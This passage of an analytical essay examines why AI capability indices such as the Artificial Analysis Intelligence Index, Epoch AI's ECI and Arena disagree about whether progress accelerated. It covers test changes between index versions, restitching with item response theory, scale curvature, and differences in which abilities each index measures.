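| 3.0 | 2 Sept 2025 | – | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom (tasks for agents) | revised |
| 4.0 | Jan 2026 | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience (knowledge and false answers), CritPt (research physics) | agents, coding, science and general 25% each |
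| 4.1 | 16 June 2026 | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking, second version of GDPval-AA | agents 34%, coding 24%, science 24%, general 18% |
| 4.2 | 4 Sept 2026 | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase (business projects), GDP.pdf (long documents) | agents 30%, general 30%, coding 20%, science 20% |
| 4.3 | Sept 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | as in 4.2 |
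| 5.0 | 27 Oct 2026 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, old CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, 40 hard CritPt questions | knowledge work, coding, science and general 25% each |
| 5.0.1 | Nov 2026 | – | new grading for CritPt | unchanged |

None of the seven tests from version 2.0 remains in the index unchanged. The closest match is HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam. The index has also moved from exam questions towards long tasks for agents, and tests with private questions or answers have grown from 20% of the weight in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5.0.

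No version of the index since the start of 2025 has lasted six months. OpenAI released o1 during the version 1 series and GPT-5 one day after version 2.2 began, so measuring growth between those two models means crossing at least three version breaks. The breaks also tend to come when models are improving quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) said when announcing version 4.2 that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during several large releases, then brought some forward because the frontier was moving so fast.

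### The same models before and after a break

The change from version 3.0 to 4.0 lowered the best score by 23 points. AIgazine lists the last leaders under version 3.0 as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both at 73, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 70. VentureBeat reported that no model scored above 50 under version 4.0. GPT-5.2 still came first. It also had the top score on CritPt, one of the new tests, with only 11.5%.

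Later breaks lowered some models' scores much more than others', so adding the same number of points back to every score would not correct them. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) recorded the scores on 7 June, nine days before version 4.1. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted several scores in August, shortly before version 4.2. The next table compares these and the company's own figures with the scores after each break.

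| Break | Model | Before | After | Change (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | −5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |
| | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −12 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −8 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | −17 |
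| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |
| 4.3 to 5.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| | GLM-5.3 | at least 42 | 32 | at least −10 |

Some models even changed places. MiMo-V2.5-Pro went from about two points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro before version 4.1 to two points behind afterwards. The later DeepSeek model went from a point ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna in August to two points behind in September. No formula that converts old scores to new ones while keeping them in the same order can reproduce those reversals. Converting the scores properly requires the results on the individual tests.

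Version 5.0 raised some scores and lowered others. GPT-6 Astra gained 4 points, while GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, lost at least 10. The gap between them grew from at most 11 points under version 4.3 to 25. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, attributes the open-weight models' fall to the private questions, which developers can't tune their models to. That may be part of the reason, but version 5.0 also gave more weight to demanding scientific work. Most open-weight models scored below 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science, whose questions are public.

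Minor updates can also change scores. In August 2026, version 4.1.1 changed the AI model that grades three of the tests and updated a fourth test. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), most models' scores moved by less than a point, with a slight rise overall, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The company had estimated a 95% margin of error of less than one point either way, but it based that estimate on repeated runs of the same tests, so the margin doesn't cover a change of grader. The company also changed two graders and re-anchored the GDPval-AA ratings while version 4.0 was in use.

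### How new tests change the yearly rate

Removing questions that two models both solve widens the gap between their scores, as the CritPt test shows. Its second version has 70 questions, but Artificial Analysis leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved in every attempt. On the other 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%, a gap of 11 percentage points. If both models also solve all 30 easy questions, their scores on the full set are 84% and 78%, a gap of 6.3 points before rounding.

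Removing the easy questions therefore makes the gap 1.75 times as large (70 divided by 40). If one of these models had come out a year after the other, the yearly rate on this test would also be 1.75 times as high, without any change in what either model can do.

Changes to the whole index have the same effect. Claude Opus 4.8 led Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 4.2 points under version 4.0 and by 10 points under version 4.1. The time between their releases didn't change, so the yearly rate from the Gemini model to the Claude model became about 2.4 times as high. Part of the increase came from the new tests and part from the larger weight for agent tasks.

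A new version can also make growth look slower. Claude Opus 5 led the older Claude Fable 5 by about 3 points under version 4.1.1, assuming the grading update barely changed Fable 5's score of 60, but by only 1 point under version 4.3. Over the same months, GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 4 points under version 4.2 to 6 under version 4.3. Artificial Analysis reported that Astra was 19.2 percentage points ahead on the new Terminal-Bench, which has a weight of 10% and so accounts for 1.9 of the 6 points.

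Even the gap between two settings of one model can change with the index version. Developers let users choose how much effort a model puts into an answer. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings were 10 points apart under version 4.3 and 20 points apart under version 5.0.

Across these versions, the best published score was 73 in December 2025, 50 in January 2026, 64.9 in early June, 60 a week later, 63 in August, 53 in September and 58 in late October. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A straight line from the first score to the last falls by almost 9 points a year, even though the best score rose within each of versions 4.0, 4.1 and 5.

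One could instead ignore the drops and add up the gains within each version, much as statisticians link price indices whose baskets of goods change. The resulting series would rise, but it would combine points of different sizes, because a given improvement was worth 4.2 points in one version and 10 in the next. The acceleration ratio has the same problem, because a ratio above 1 could simply mean that the later version spreads the models' scores further apart.

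Retesting every old model on the current tests would put them all on one version, but that hasn't happened so far. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of language-model designs, matched 87 models from it to pages on the Artificial Analysis site. By 2 November, only 15 of them had a total score on version 5.0.

Even complete retesting would show little about the early years. If most current open-weight models score below 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science, models from 2023 would probably all score close to zero, so their scores wouldn't distinguish weak models from much weaker ones.

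### An independent replay

Restitching lets an index keep old results while using new tests. The datamager index, used in the earlier comparison with the ECI, covers four versions this way.

The replay is based on the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The SAT's questions change every year, but its scores stay comparable because examiners repeat some questions whose difficulty they already know, which links one year's candidates to the next. datamager considers reusing old questions unsafe in AI because benchmarks leak into the training data. The replay therefore uses released models as the link, and their frozen scores help determine how difficult the new tests are.

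Suppose a model with a fixed ability of 150 scored 90% on an old test and scores 20% on its replacement, which has a steepness of 0.1. The logistic equation for stitched indices then gives the new test a difficulty of about 164. If a newer model scores 60% on the new test, its ability is about 168. The top score on an average that contained only the old test, and then only the new one, would have fallen from 90 to 60, even though the best model's ability had risen by 18 points.

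datamager fixed o1 at 1,200 to remind readers of chess, where that number marks a solid club player. GPT-4 Turbo comes out at 530. Despite the resemblance, the scores are not chess-style ratings, and differences between them don't give win rates.

datamager's two recent rates, 519 and 302 points a year on a scale unlike the ECI's, give a fast and a slow scenario. By the end of 2027, the two scenarios are 321 points apart, about as much as the frontier gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. So even with the scale problem solved, the projection depends heavily on which stretch of the past one extends.

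The main evidence in datamager's favour is that old models kept their scores to within 1% when remeasured after a version change that moved Artificial Analysis's published scores by about 30% on average. But this check is partly circular, because if the old models' fixed scores determine how difficult the new tests are, those tests will tend to reproduce the old scores. The result does show that the gaps between the old models stayed roughly the same, but it is much weaker evidence of how far above them a new model belongs.

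Fewer tests also now carry over between versions. Seven of the ten tests in version 3.0 carried over to version 4.0. Only four tests carried over unchanged from version 4.3 to version 5.0, and all four had joined the index in September. No test in version 5.0 was in version 3.0 in the same form, so the two can only be linked through models tested in between. Each step in that link adds some error. Three steps with independent errors of 20 points each, for example, would give a combined error of about 35 points.

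datamager's own standard for a healthy index is at least three tests harder than the best model can comfortably handle, with no test supplying more than 40% of the measurement. The replay's two such tests fall short of the first condition. And with the code unpublished, nobody else can check how much a different choice of tests or models would change this one blogger's rates.

datamager also used the two rates to forecast when each test would become too easy, meaning that the best models would score above 90%. GPQA Diamond had already reached that point, Terminal-Bench 2.1 had until about October 2026, AA-LCR and CritPt until early 2027, and τ³-Banking and SciCode until after 2028. By the end of October, Artificial Analysis had removed or replaced all six. It replaced τ³-Banking because it wanted broader business tasks, so a test can leave the index long before models master it. Anyone who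 continues the replay will have to link it to new tests more often than the forecasts suggest.

### The company's Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched its own remedy, the Progress Index, on the same day as version 5.0. The company says the index tracks capability "over time on one continuous scale". Like datamager's replay, it uses item response theory. IT之家 adds that the index covers the main language models released since November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and that its design draws on the ECI.

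On its trends page, Artificial Analysis now uses the Progress Index to chart capability over time and the falling price of a given level of capability. It still uses the Intelligence Index to rank the current leaders. Without published values for the Progress Index, there is no yearly rate to compare with datamager's 519 and 302.

The company behind the Progress Index has better access to the data than an outsider working from archived pages. It can test a model on old and new tests at the same time, and could run more old models where too few have taken both. But the index still depends on the company's choice of tests. If those tests increasingly favour agents, item response theory can adjust for their difficulty, but not for the change in what they measure.

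The index also shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. Under version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task. A frontier drawn from the highest settings therefore rises both when models improve and when developers allow more computation per answer. This is a reasonable way to measure the best available performance, but if the highest settings have become more expensive over time, it would overstate how much more a user gets for the same money.

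### Estimated scores for older models

Restitching also can't fix scores that never came from a test. Artificial Analysis labelled the Intelligence Index scores of some models, especially older ones, as estimates, with independent evaluations to follow. In a discussion of an analysis that used these scores for long-run trends, YafahEdelman objected that the early part of the trend lines came from a source nobody knew anything about. The analyst had already acknowledged that it was unclear how Artificial Analysis made the estimates, and that the company's data feed didn't clearly mark them.

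A small error in an early score can create or hide an acceleration. Suppose the best model scores 20 at the start of 2023, 35 a year later and 50 a year after that. Growth is a steady 15 points a year, and the acceleration ratio is 1. The next table shows how the ratio changes if some of those scores are estimates that are off by 5 points.

| Error | First year's gain | Second year's gain | Acceleration ratio |
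|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| 2023 score 5 too high | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 2023 score 5 too low | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 2023 and 2024 scores both 5 too high | 15 | 10 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the estimates are consistent with each other, so the early trend looks sound. The false slowdown appears only where the data switch from estimates to test results.

The analyst replied that the estimated scores looked generally reasonable, and that starting the analysis in July 2024, when most scores came from the company's own tests, gave similar results. This is some reassurance about that analysis, but it doesn't help show whether growth sped up in 2024, because a series that starts in July 2024 has almost no data from before the supposed change.

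The replay could have the same weakness. Its line begins in early 2023, but its oldest archived pages date from 2025, so the scores of the earliest models come from results Artificial Analysis published long after their release. If estimates affected those results, the rate of more than 600 points a year before o1 is less reliable than the later rates. The comparison of growth before and after GPT-5 depends on newer models, and by then the company was running most of the tests itself. But Raschka's gallery still records an estimated total under version 5.0 wherever the company hasn't finished its own evaluation.

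## Whether the indices measure on the same scale

Two indices can disagree about acceleration even if they track the same progress and neither changes its tests. This happens if equal steps in ability earn different numbers of points at the bottom and the top of a scale. If this were the only cause, a single formula would convert one index into the other, and the disagreement would be about units.

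### Steady growth on a curved scale

Suppose the best model's ability rises by one unit every year. The table shows its score on a test with difficulty 0 and steepness 1 in the logistic equation, and its average score on three tests with difficulties of −3, 0 and 3.

| Ability | Score on one test | Yearly gain | Average of three tests | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | – | 28.6% | – |
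| −1 | 27% | 15 | 38.9% | 10.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 23 | 50.0% | 11.1 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 61.1% | 11.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 71.4% | 10.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 81.7% | 10.2 |

Although ability grew at the same pace throughout, the first three scores on the single test give an acceleration ratio of 1.5, and the last three give 0.5.

Averaging tests of different difficulty nearly removes the effect, because one test becomes informative as scores on another level off. But this works only while the tests cover the models' range of ability. As ability rises to 4 and then 5, the average gains only 8.7 and 5.4 points, since even the hardest test is becoming easy. If the publisher replaces the easiest test with one of difficulty 6 when ability is 4, the average drops from 90% to 61%, then gains 10.4 points over the next year instead of 5.4. Apart from the drop when the test changes, growth seems to recover, even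 though the models are improving no faster than before.

Scores on real tests move along the curve at different speeds. With Epoch AI's steepness values, a frontier that gains 14 ECI points a year moves 1.1 logistic units each year on WeirdML, much as in the example. On ARC-AGI it moves 2.9 units a year, enough to raise a score from 12% to 72%.

### What a curve does to the acceleration ratio

Shifting or stretching a scale leaves the acceleration ratio unchanged, but a curved conversion multiplies the gains in the two periods by different amounts. For small gains, the result is roughly

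measured ratio = true ratio × (slope of the curve in the later period ÷ slope in the earlier period)

If a test's score s is a logistic function of capability with steepness α, the slope of the curve is αs(1 − s), which is 0.25α at a score of 50% and 0.16α at 80%. If the frontier scores near 50% in the first period and near 80% in the second, the measured ratio of second-period to first-period growth is about 0.64 times the true ratio. A true speed-up of 1.5 would then appear as about 0.96, which looks like steady growth.

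Other scales can make steady exponential growth look like acceleration. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5, which has a METR time horizon of 293 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, which has one of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than all the progress before it, but it is only 1.3 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, each year adds eight times as many minutes as the year before, so the acceleration ratio is 8 in minutes and 1 in doublings.

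### Where a stitched index gets its steps

A stitched index converts test scores back into ability, which undoes the curve correctly only if the logistic curve is the right one. On any test with a steepness of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% converts to one unit of ability, and a rise from 50% to 88% converts to two. Ho and colleagues chose this curve for its simplicity. They assumed that scores rise roughly in proportion to ability except when a test is too hard or too easy, a pattern that a smooth S-shape approximates.

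Other S-shaped curves would do so too, such as the cumulative normal curve, which comes from the bell curve. If both curves have the same slope at 50%, a rise from 40% to 60% equals 0.81 units on either. But a rise from 1% to 5% is 1.65 units on the logistic curve and only 1.09 on the normal one.

Lewis notes that the chess rating formula moved from the normal to the logistic curve because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy for a similar comparison of the two curves. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. Lewis reports that it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve.

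Lewis thinks the choice of curve hardly affects the broad trend, though it can change the distances between neighbouring models. An acceleration ratio over a year or two depends on those distances. The problem is probably worst at the frontier. Ho and colleagues point out that few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most results there lie on the flat part of the curve, and their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. Epoch AI requires every model to have four scores between 10% and 90%, which helps because the candidate curves nearly agree over most of that range.

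More data would not fully solve the problem. Replacing every ability C in a stitched index with e^C, and changing the equation to take the logarithm first, would leave every predicted score the same but turn steady growth into exponential growth. The main argument for the original scale is that it gives the curves of all tests the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. Lewis doubts that real benchmarks share one shape. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

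School testing has the same difficulty. Lewis writes that when examiners join tests for different ages into one scale, the method they use may affect whether children seem to learn faster or slower as they grow up.

### The argument that no scale is right

Lewis argues that AI capability has no good y-axis. A benchmark score is linked to the skill the test measures, and that skill is linked to what people actually care about. Both links need to hold only roughly to show that one model is better than another, but they must hold almost exactly to show that one improvement was twice as large as another. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call the first 50% better.

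On this view, Arena's scale has a real unit, since a given gap always multiplies the odds of winning a vote by the same amount. But that unit measures success in votes, which could relate to capability in many ways. A stitched index lacks a similar unit because its tests aren't equally steep. For example, one extra ECI point raises the odds of success by about 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI.

Steepness also bears on Lewis's doubts about the 2024 speed-up. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, according to a rough calculation in the essay. The logistic equation is supposed to allow for steepness. If it does this imperfectly, growth could seem to speed up just because new tests have entered the index.

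METR's tasks may also combine two different scales. The shortest are single software actions, while most of the longer ones require many actions in a row, which magnifies small differences in how reliably models complete each step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. METR fits one curve to both kinds of task. Editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers its time horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Lewis finds that growth in METR's measure sped up around when models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones.

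This account of the 2024 speed-up is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Lewis calls it far from conclusive, because newer benchmarks could really be steeper and the index could be correcting for that properly.

The best reply to Lewis is that a scale can be useful without being the only correct one, for example if it predicts results that weren't used to build it. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post on LessWrong, describes ADeLe, a system whose scales refer to the difficulty of questions instead of success rates. ADeLe is at least about as good as other methods at predicting whether a model will answer a given question correctly, and its predictions hold up better on material unlike the data used to build it.

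A scale is also easier to trust if it rises linearly with something that has a natural unit. Ho and colleagues' formula linearly relates ability to the logarithm of the time horizon. They fitted it to about 60% of the models METR had tested and checked it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 62% for the median benchmark with enough data. Under their formula, one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points on the ECI, so steady growth on the ECI would mean a steady doubling time.

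Lewis answers that METR computes the time horizon with almost the same logistic equation, using the logarithm of a task's length in place of its difficulty. In METR's data, a model's time horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6% of tasks it solves. The two measures therefore match partly because they use nearly the same method. I still would not dismiss the match, because METR measured task lengths by timing people, and the equation did not guarantee that tasks would get harder for models so regularly as they got longer.

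The logistic curve and the cut-off line fitted the scores equally well, however, so prediction alone can't determine the spacing between models. Agreement between benchmarks can't either. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, so they mostly put models in a similar order, but a rank correlation ignores the distances between models.

### Plotting one index against another

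Plotting scores on one index against scores on another, for models that have both, can show whether curvature explains the divergence, even if the true scale is unknown. If the points lie on a straight line, curvature can't be the cause. If they lie on a curve, the change in its slope shows how much of the difference in growth the curvature can explain. If they scatter widely around any curve, the indices measure different things.

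Five models from June 2026 (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) lie almost on a straight line when their scores on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are plotted against their ECI scores. All five are within about 1.2 points of the line, and one ECI point corresponds to about one index point. This fits the made-up average of three tests, which is nearly straight in the middle of its range. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives January scores of 51 for GPT-5.2 and 49 for Claude Opus 4.5, which are 5 and 3 points below the line. The grading changes during version 4.0 may explain the difference.

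The restitched Artificial Analysis data look more like a bend in the relationship between the two scales. Datamager's index rises by 51 points for each ECI point between o1 and GPT-5, but by only 30 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A curve that flattens above GPT-5 would explain the whole disagreement about these three models, but this is a weak test because some curve will fit any three models that both indices put in the same order. From GPT-4 Turbo to o1, the index rises by 40 to 45 points per ECI point, depending on the version of GPT-4 Turbo, so the curve would have to get steeper before it flattened. No curve can explain why the two indices rank some open-weight models differently.

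The next table gives a larger comparison, using ten models whose versions match closely in Arena and the ECI. The Arena ratings come from CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the top thirty from March 2026, and the ECI scores come from Epoch AI's September edition. The last column shows how far each rating is from the best-fitting straight line.

| Model | ECI | Arena rating | Distance from the line (arithmetic) |
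|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 1,485 | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 1,502 | +12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 1,493 | +4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 1,486 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 1,474 | +6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 1,455 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 1,453 | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 1,453 | −1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145.8 | 1,448 | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.4 | 1,449 | +6 |

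On the fitted line, one ECI point corresponds to about 4.5 Arena points, and the line explains 85% of the variation in Arena ratings. A curve explains less than 0.1 percentage points more. Adding five models whose versions match less exactly changes these figures to 4.4 points and 83%. The data show no sign of a bend, but ten models are too few to rule one out, since a curve whose slope halves between the bottom and the top of the table would fit almost as well.

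The ratings typically miss the line by about 8 Arena points, compared with the 5 or so expected from the published margins of error. Refitting the ECI adds some further error. Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Opus 4.5 by 3 ECI points in September, but by only about 1 on Epoch AI's November page, *Claude Opus 4.6*. On the line, that change corresponds to about 9 Arena points. Still, the misses seem to depend on the company. Both OpenAI models are well below the line and all three Claude Opus models are above it, a pattern that a single curve for all models would not produce.

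The cutoff at thirty also excludes some of the models furthest from the line. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are missing from CodeSOTA's list, and at their high reasoning settings both rank below Gemini 2.5 Pro in Arena's November ranking. If we give them Gemini's 1,448 points, which is probably too high, GPT-5.2 is 35 points below the line. A straight line refitted to include both models explains only about 59% of the variation.

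Among older models, ECI scores and Arena ratings are too scattered for any curve to fit. GPT-4.5, gpt-oss-20b (a small open-weight model from OpenAI) and o1-mini are within one point of each other on the ECI, at about 137. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* gave GPT-4.5 a rating of 1,441 in autumn 2025. A later Arena ranking gives gpt-oss-20b 1,317, and o1-mini's place in the November ranking implies a rating between roughly 1,317 and 1,342. GPT-4.5 is therefore at least about 100 Arena points above the other two. Errors in the ECI could explain this gap only if one of its scores were wrong by more than 20 points.

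Comparing models from a single company removes some of this scatter, and a bend does appear among Anthropic's models, shown in the next table. Claude 3 Opus has no printed rating, so its range comes from its rank.

| From | To | ECI gain | Arena gain | Arena points per ECI point (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude Opus 4.1 | 17.9 | 107 to 132 | 6.0 to 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.5 | 53 | 5.0 |
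| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 7.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

The first two rows suggest that Arena's scale bends slightly relative to the ECI's, which would reduce an acceleration ratio of 1 on the ECI to between 0.7 and 0.8 on Arena. That could explain part of Arena's slower long-run growth. Explaining its near-standstill in the first half of 2026 would require a much sharper bend, with Arena's scale almost flat above an ECI of 155. The scale could flatten this way if voters can't tell good answers apart.

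Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has an Arena rating of 1,527, while Claude Fable 5.2, which holds the ECI record of 174 according to Globaia, has 1,502. If Arena ratings always rose with ECI scores, Gemini 4 Carbon would need an ECI above 174, higher than any score Epoch AI had published by mid-November. Unless Epoch AI had not yet scored Gemini 4 Carbon and it would set a new record, a flattening of Arena's scale can't explain why Anthropic's ECI gains barely raised its Arena ratings.

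## Whether the indices test the same abilities

Two indices can rank the same models in a different order because they test different abilities, which converting between their scales can't explain. If models start improving faster at coding but continue to improve at the same slow pace at conversation, an index made of coding tests will rise faster than before and one made of chat votes won't, though both could be accurate.

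### What each index contains

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current ECI, up from 41 in its earlier overview. The table sorts them roughly by subject, though some fit in more than one row because many coding tests also require long agentic tasks.

| Subject | Benchmarks | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reading and common sense | 15 | 25% | MMLU, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag |
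| Coding, machine learning and computer security | 13 | 22% | SWE-bench Verified, MirrorCode, Cybench |
| Mathematics | 8 | 14% | FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 |
| Office and computer tasks for agents | 7 | 12% | OSWorld, Remote Labor Index |
| Puzzles, images and trick questions | 5 | 8% | ARC-AGI, SimpleBench |
| Games | 4 | 7% | Chess Puzzles, BALROG |
| Long texts and writing | 4 | 7% | Fiction.liveBench |
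| Hard to place | 3 | 5% | Surface Evolver Bench |

These shares are not weights, because some scores influence a model's estimated ability in a stitched index more than others. If all scores are equally noisy, a score's influence is roughly proportional to α²p(1 − p), where α is the test's steepness and p is the model's expected score. ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML when a model scores 50% on both. A test on which a model scores 95% has about a fifth of the influence it would have at 50%.

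The old reading and knowledge tests therefore matter a lot for 2023 models but hardly at all for 2026 models, which developers rarely run on them anyway. Newer additions matter mostly for recent models. According to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the institute had begun tracking 22 more benchmarks in about a month. The first nine cover agent work, computer security, algorithm engineering, forecasting and research physics. Seven of the latest additions went into the ECI. An acceleration ratio that spans 2024 thus compares growth on one mixture of tests with growth on another.

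The four categories of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index have equal weight. Tasks that a model carries out over many steps with tools make up 60% of the index, and questions it answers directly make up 40%. No test is devoted to mathematics. A measure of how well models avoid inventing answers counts for 5% of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, gave false answers at a rate of 51% on this measure, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the current weights, that difference alone adds 2 points to Astra's index score.

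Arena says its text ranking shows which model is best "at everyday chat". The site has separate rankings for agents, web development, search and documents. The ECI includes none of Arena's votes, because Epoch AI needs scores between 0 and 1 and leaves out chess-style ratings like Arena's.

### Different leaders

GPT-6 Astra set an ECI record of 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI. Arena added the model, set to maximum effort, to its text ranking on 11 September. On 22 November the model was outside the top fifteen, so its rating was at most 1,493. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, so it would win at least 55% of votes against GPT-6 Astra.

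The indices may disagree less than they appear to. Epoch AI may not have scored Gemini 4 Carbon yet, so that model could turn out to lead both indices. GPT-6 Astra's low place could also be due to something voters dislike about OpenAI's style, since no OpenAI model is in the top fifteen.

Comparing two models from one company removes most of that second doubt. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on its index, while Arena's voters put Neon 15 points lower. The indices disagree more sharply about two versions of Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released on 25 July 2025. One reasons at length before answering and the other doesn't. In Epoch AI's September data, the reasoning version has an ECI of 144.8 and the other 139.0, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. Arena ranks the reasoning version lower, at 173rd compared with 136th.

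The Qwen models have the same developer, size and release date, so the training and use of reasoning is the most likely cause of the difference. The reasoning model scored almost 6 ECI points higher, about five months of growth at the recent pace, but voters preferred the model without reasoning. Voters don't dislike reasoning in general, since the reasoning version ranks higher for every Claude model that Arena lists both with and without it.

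Two indices can disagree about which model leads on a given date and still agree about growth. Like the boost from private testing, a penalty that voters gave every OpenAI model would distort measured growth only if it changed over time, or if the lead passed between companies that voters treat differently.

### Answers that a computer can check

The main reason to expect different abilities to grow at different speeds is reinforcement learning. A developer has a model attempt a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps behind the correct attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and code because their answers are easy to check. A letter of condolence has no correct answer to check against, so people or another AI model must judge it. If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up since 2024, progress should have sped up most in skills with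 checkable answers.

The contents of the indices fit this hypothesis. Tests with a known answer or at least some automated checks make up about 80% of the Intelligence Index by weight, while Arena's visitors vote for whatever they prefer. Growth rates for each domain would help test the hypothesis, but very few good ones exist.

Epoch AI publishes separate ECI scores for mathematics and software engineering, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to compare long-run progress across domains. The method takes each test's difficulty and steepness from the general index and then rescales the results to the usual anchors, so every domain rises at the same overall pace by construction.

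Faster growth in one domain is lost even earlier, when Epoch AI fits the general index. Suppose mathematical ability rises by two points whenever general ability rises by one. A test with a steepness of 0.1 on the mathematical scale then produces the same scores as a test with a steepness of 0.2 on the general scale, so the faster growth appears in the fit as a steeper test. Nobody can recover that growth from the steepness, because a test is also steep if its questions are all about equally hard.

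*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, avoids this by giving each model four abilities:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

Each θ is an ability, each a is the weight of that ability on a given test, b is the test's difficulty, and g is the score from guessing. The fit produced four axes, one each for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. The last axis has no data on frontier models. On the other three, the frontier showed no sign of slowing by the end of August 2026, and on agent tasks it seemed to be speeding up.

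That is some support for the hypothesis, but the data are sparse. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and a typical model has about six scores for estimating four abilities. To get stable results, the lab had to assume that each release in a model family probably improves on the last, and by more if more time has passed. This assumption pulls the estimates towards steady growth, so it could hide a real change of pace.

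The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows how unevenly a model can improve in eight weeks. The scores come from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Grading | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | automated tests | 40% | 59% |
| AutomationBench-AA | automated checks | 60% | 69% |
| GDP.pdf | AI grader with a checklist | 27% | 31% |
| AA-Briefcase | checklist and comparisons by AI judges | – | about 90 rating points higher |
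| GDPval-AA | comparisons by AI judges | – | about 45 rating points lower |

Scores rose a lot on the two tests with automated checks, and the only decline in the table is on a test without them. Within AA-Briefcase, the model's analysis improved but its presentation got worse. But GPT-6 Astra's score also fell from 72% to 68% on DeepSWE, a coding test, so the pattern has exceptions even within one pair of models.

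Other evidence fits the hypothesis less well. Growth on WeirdML V2, a coding test that a program can mark, hasn't sped up. Arena's best rating rose fastest between early 2025 and early 2026, when companies were already relying heavily on reasoning training, so chat answers seem to have benefited as well. The restitched Artificial Analysis data come mostly from tests with checkable answers, yet they show a slowdown after GPT-5. Checkability may help explain why Arena differs from the ECI, but not why the two stitched indices differ from each other.

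### One common factor

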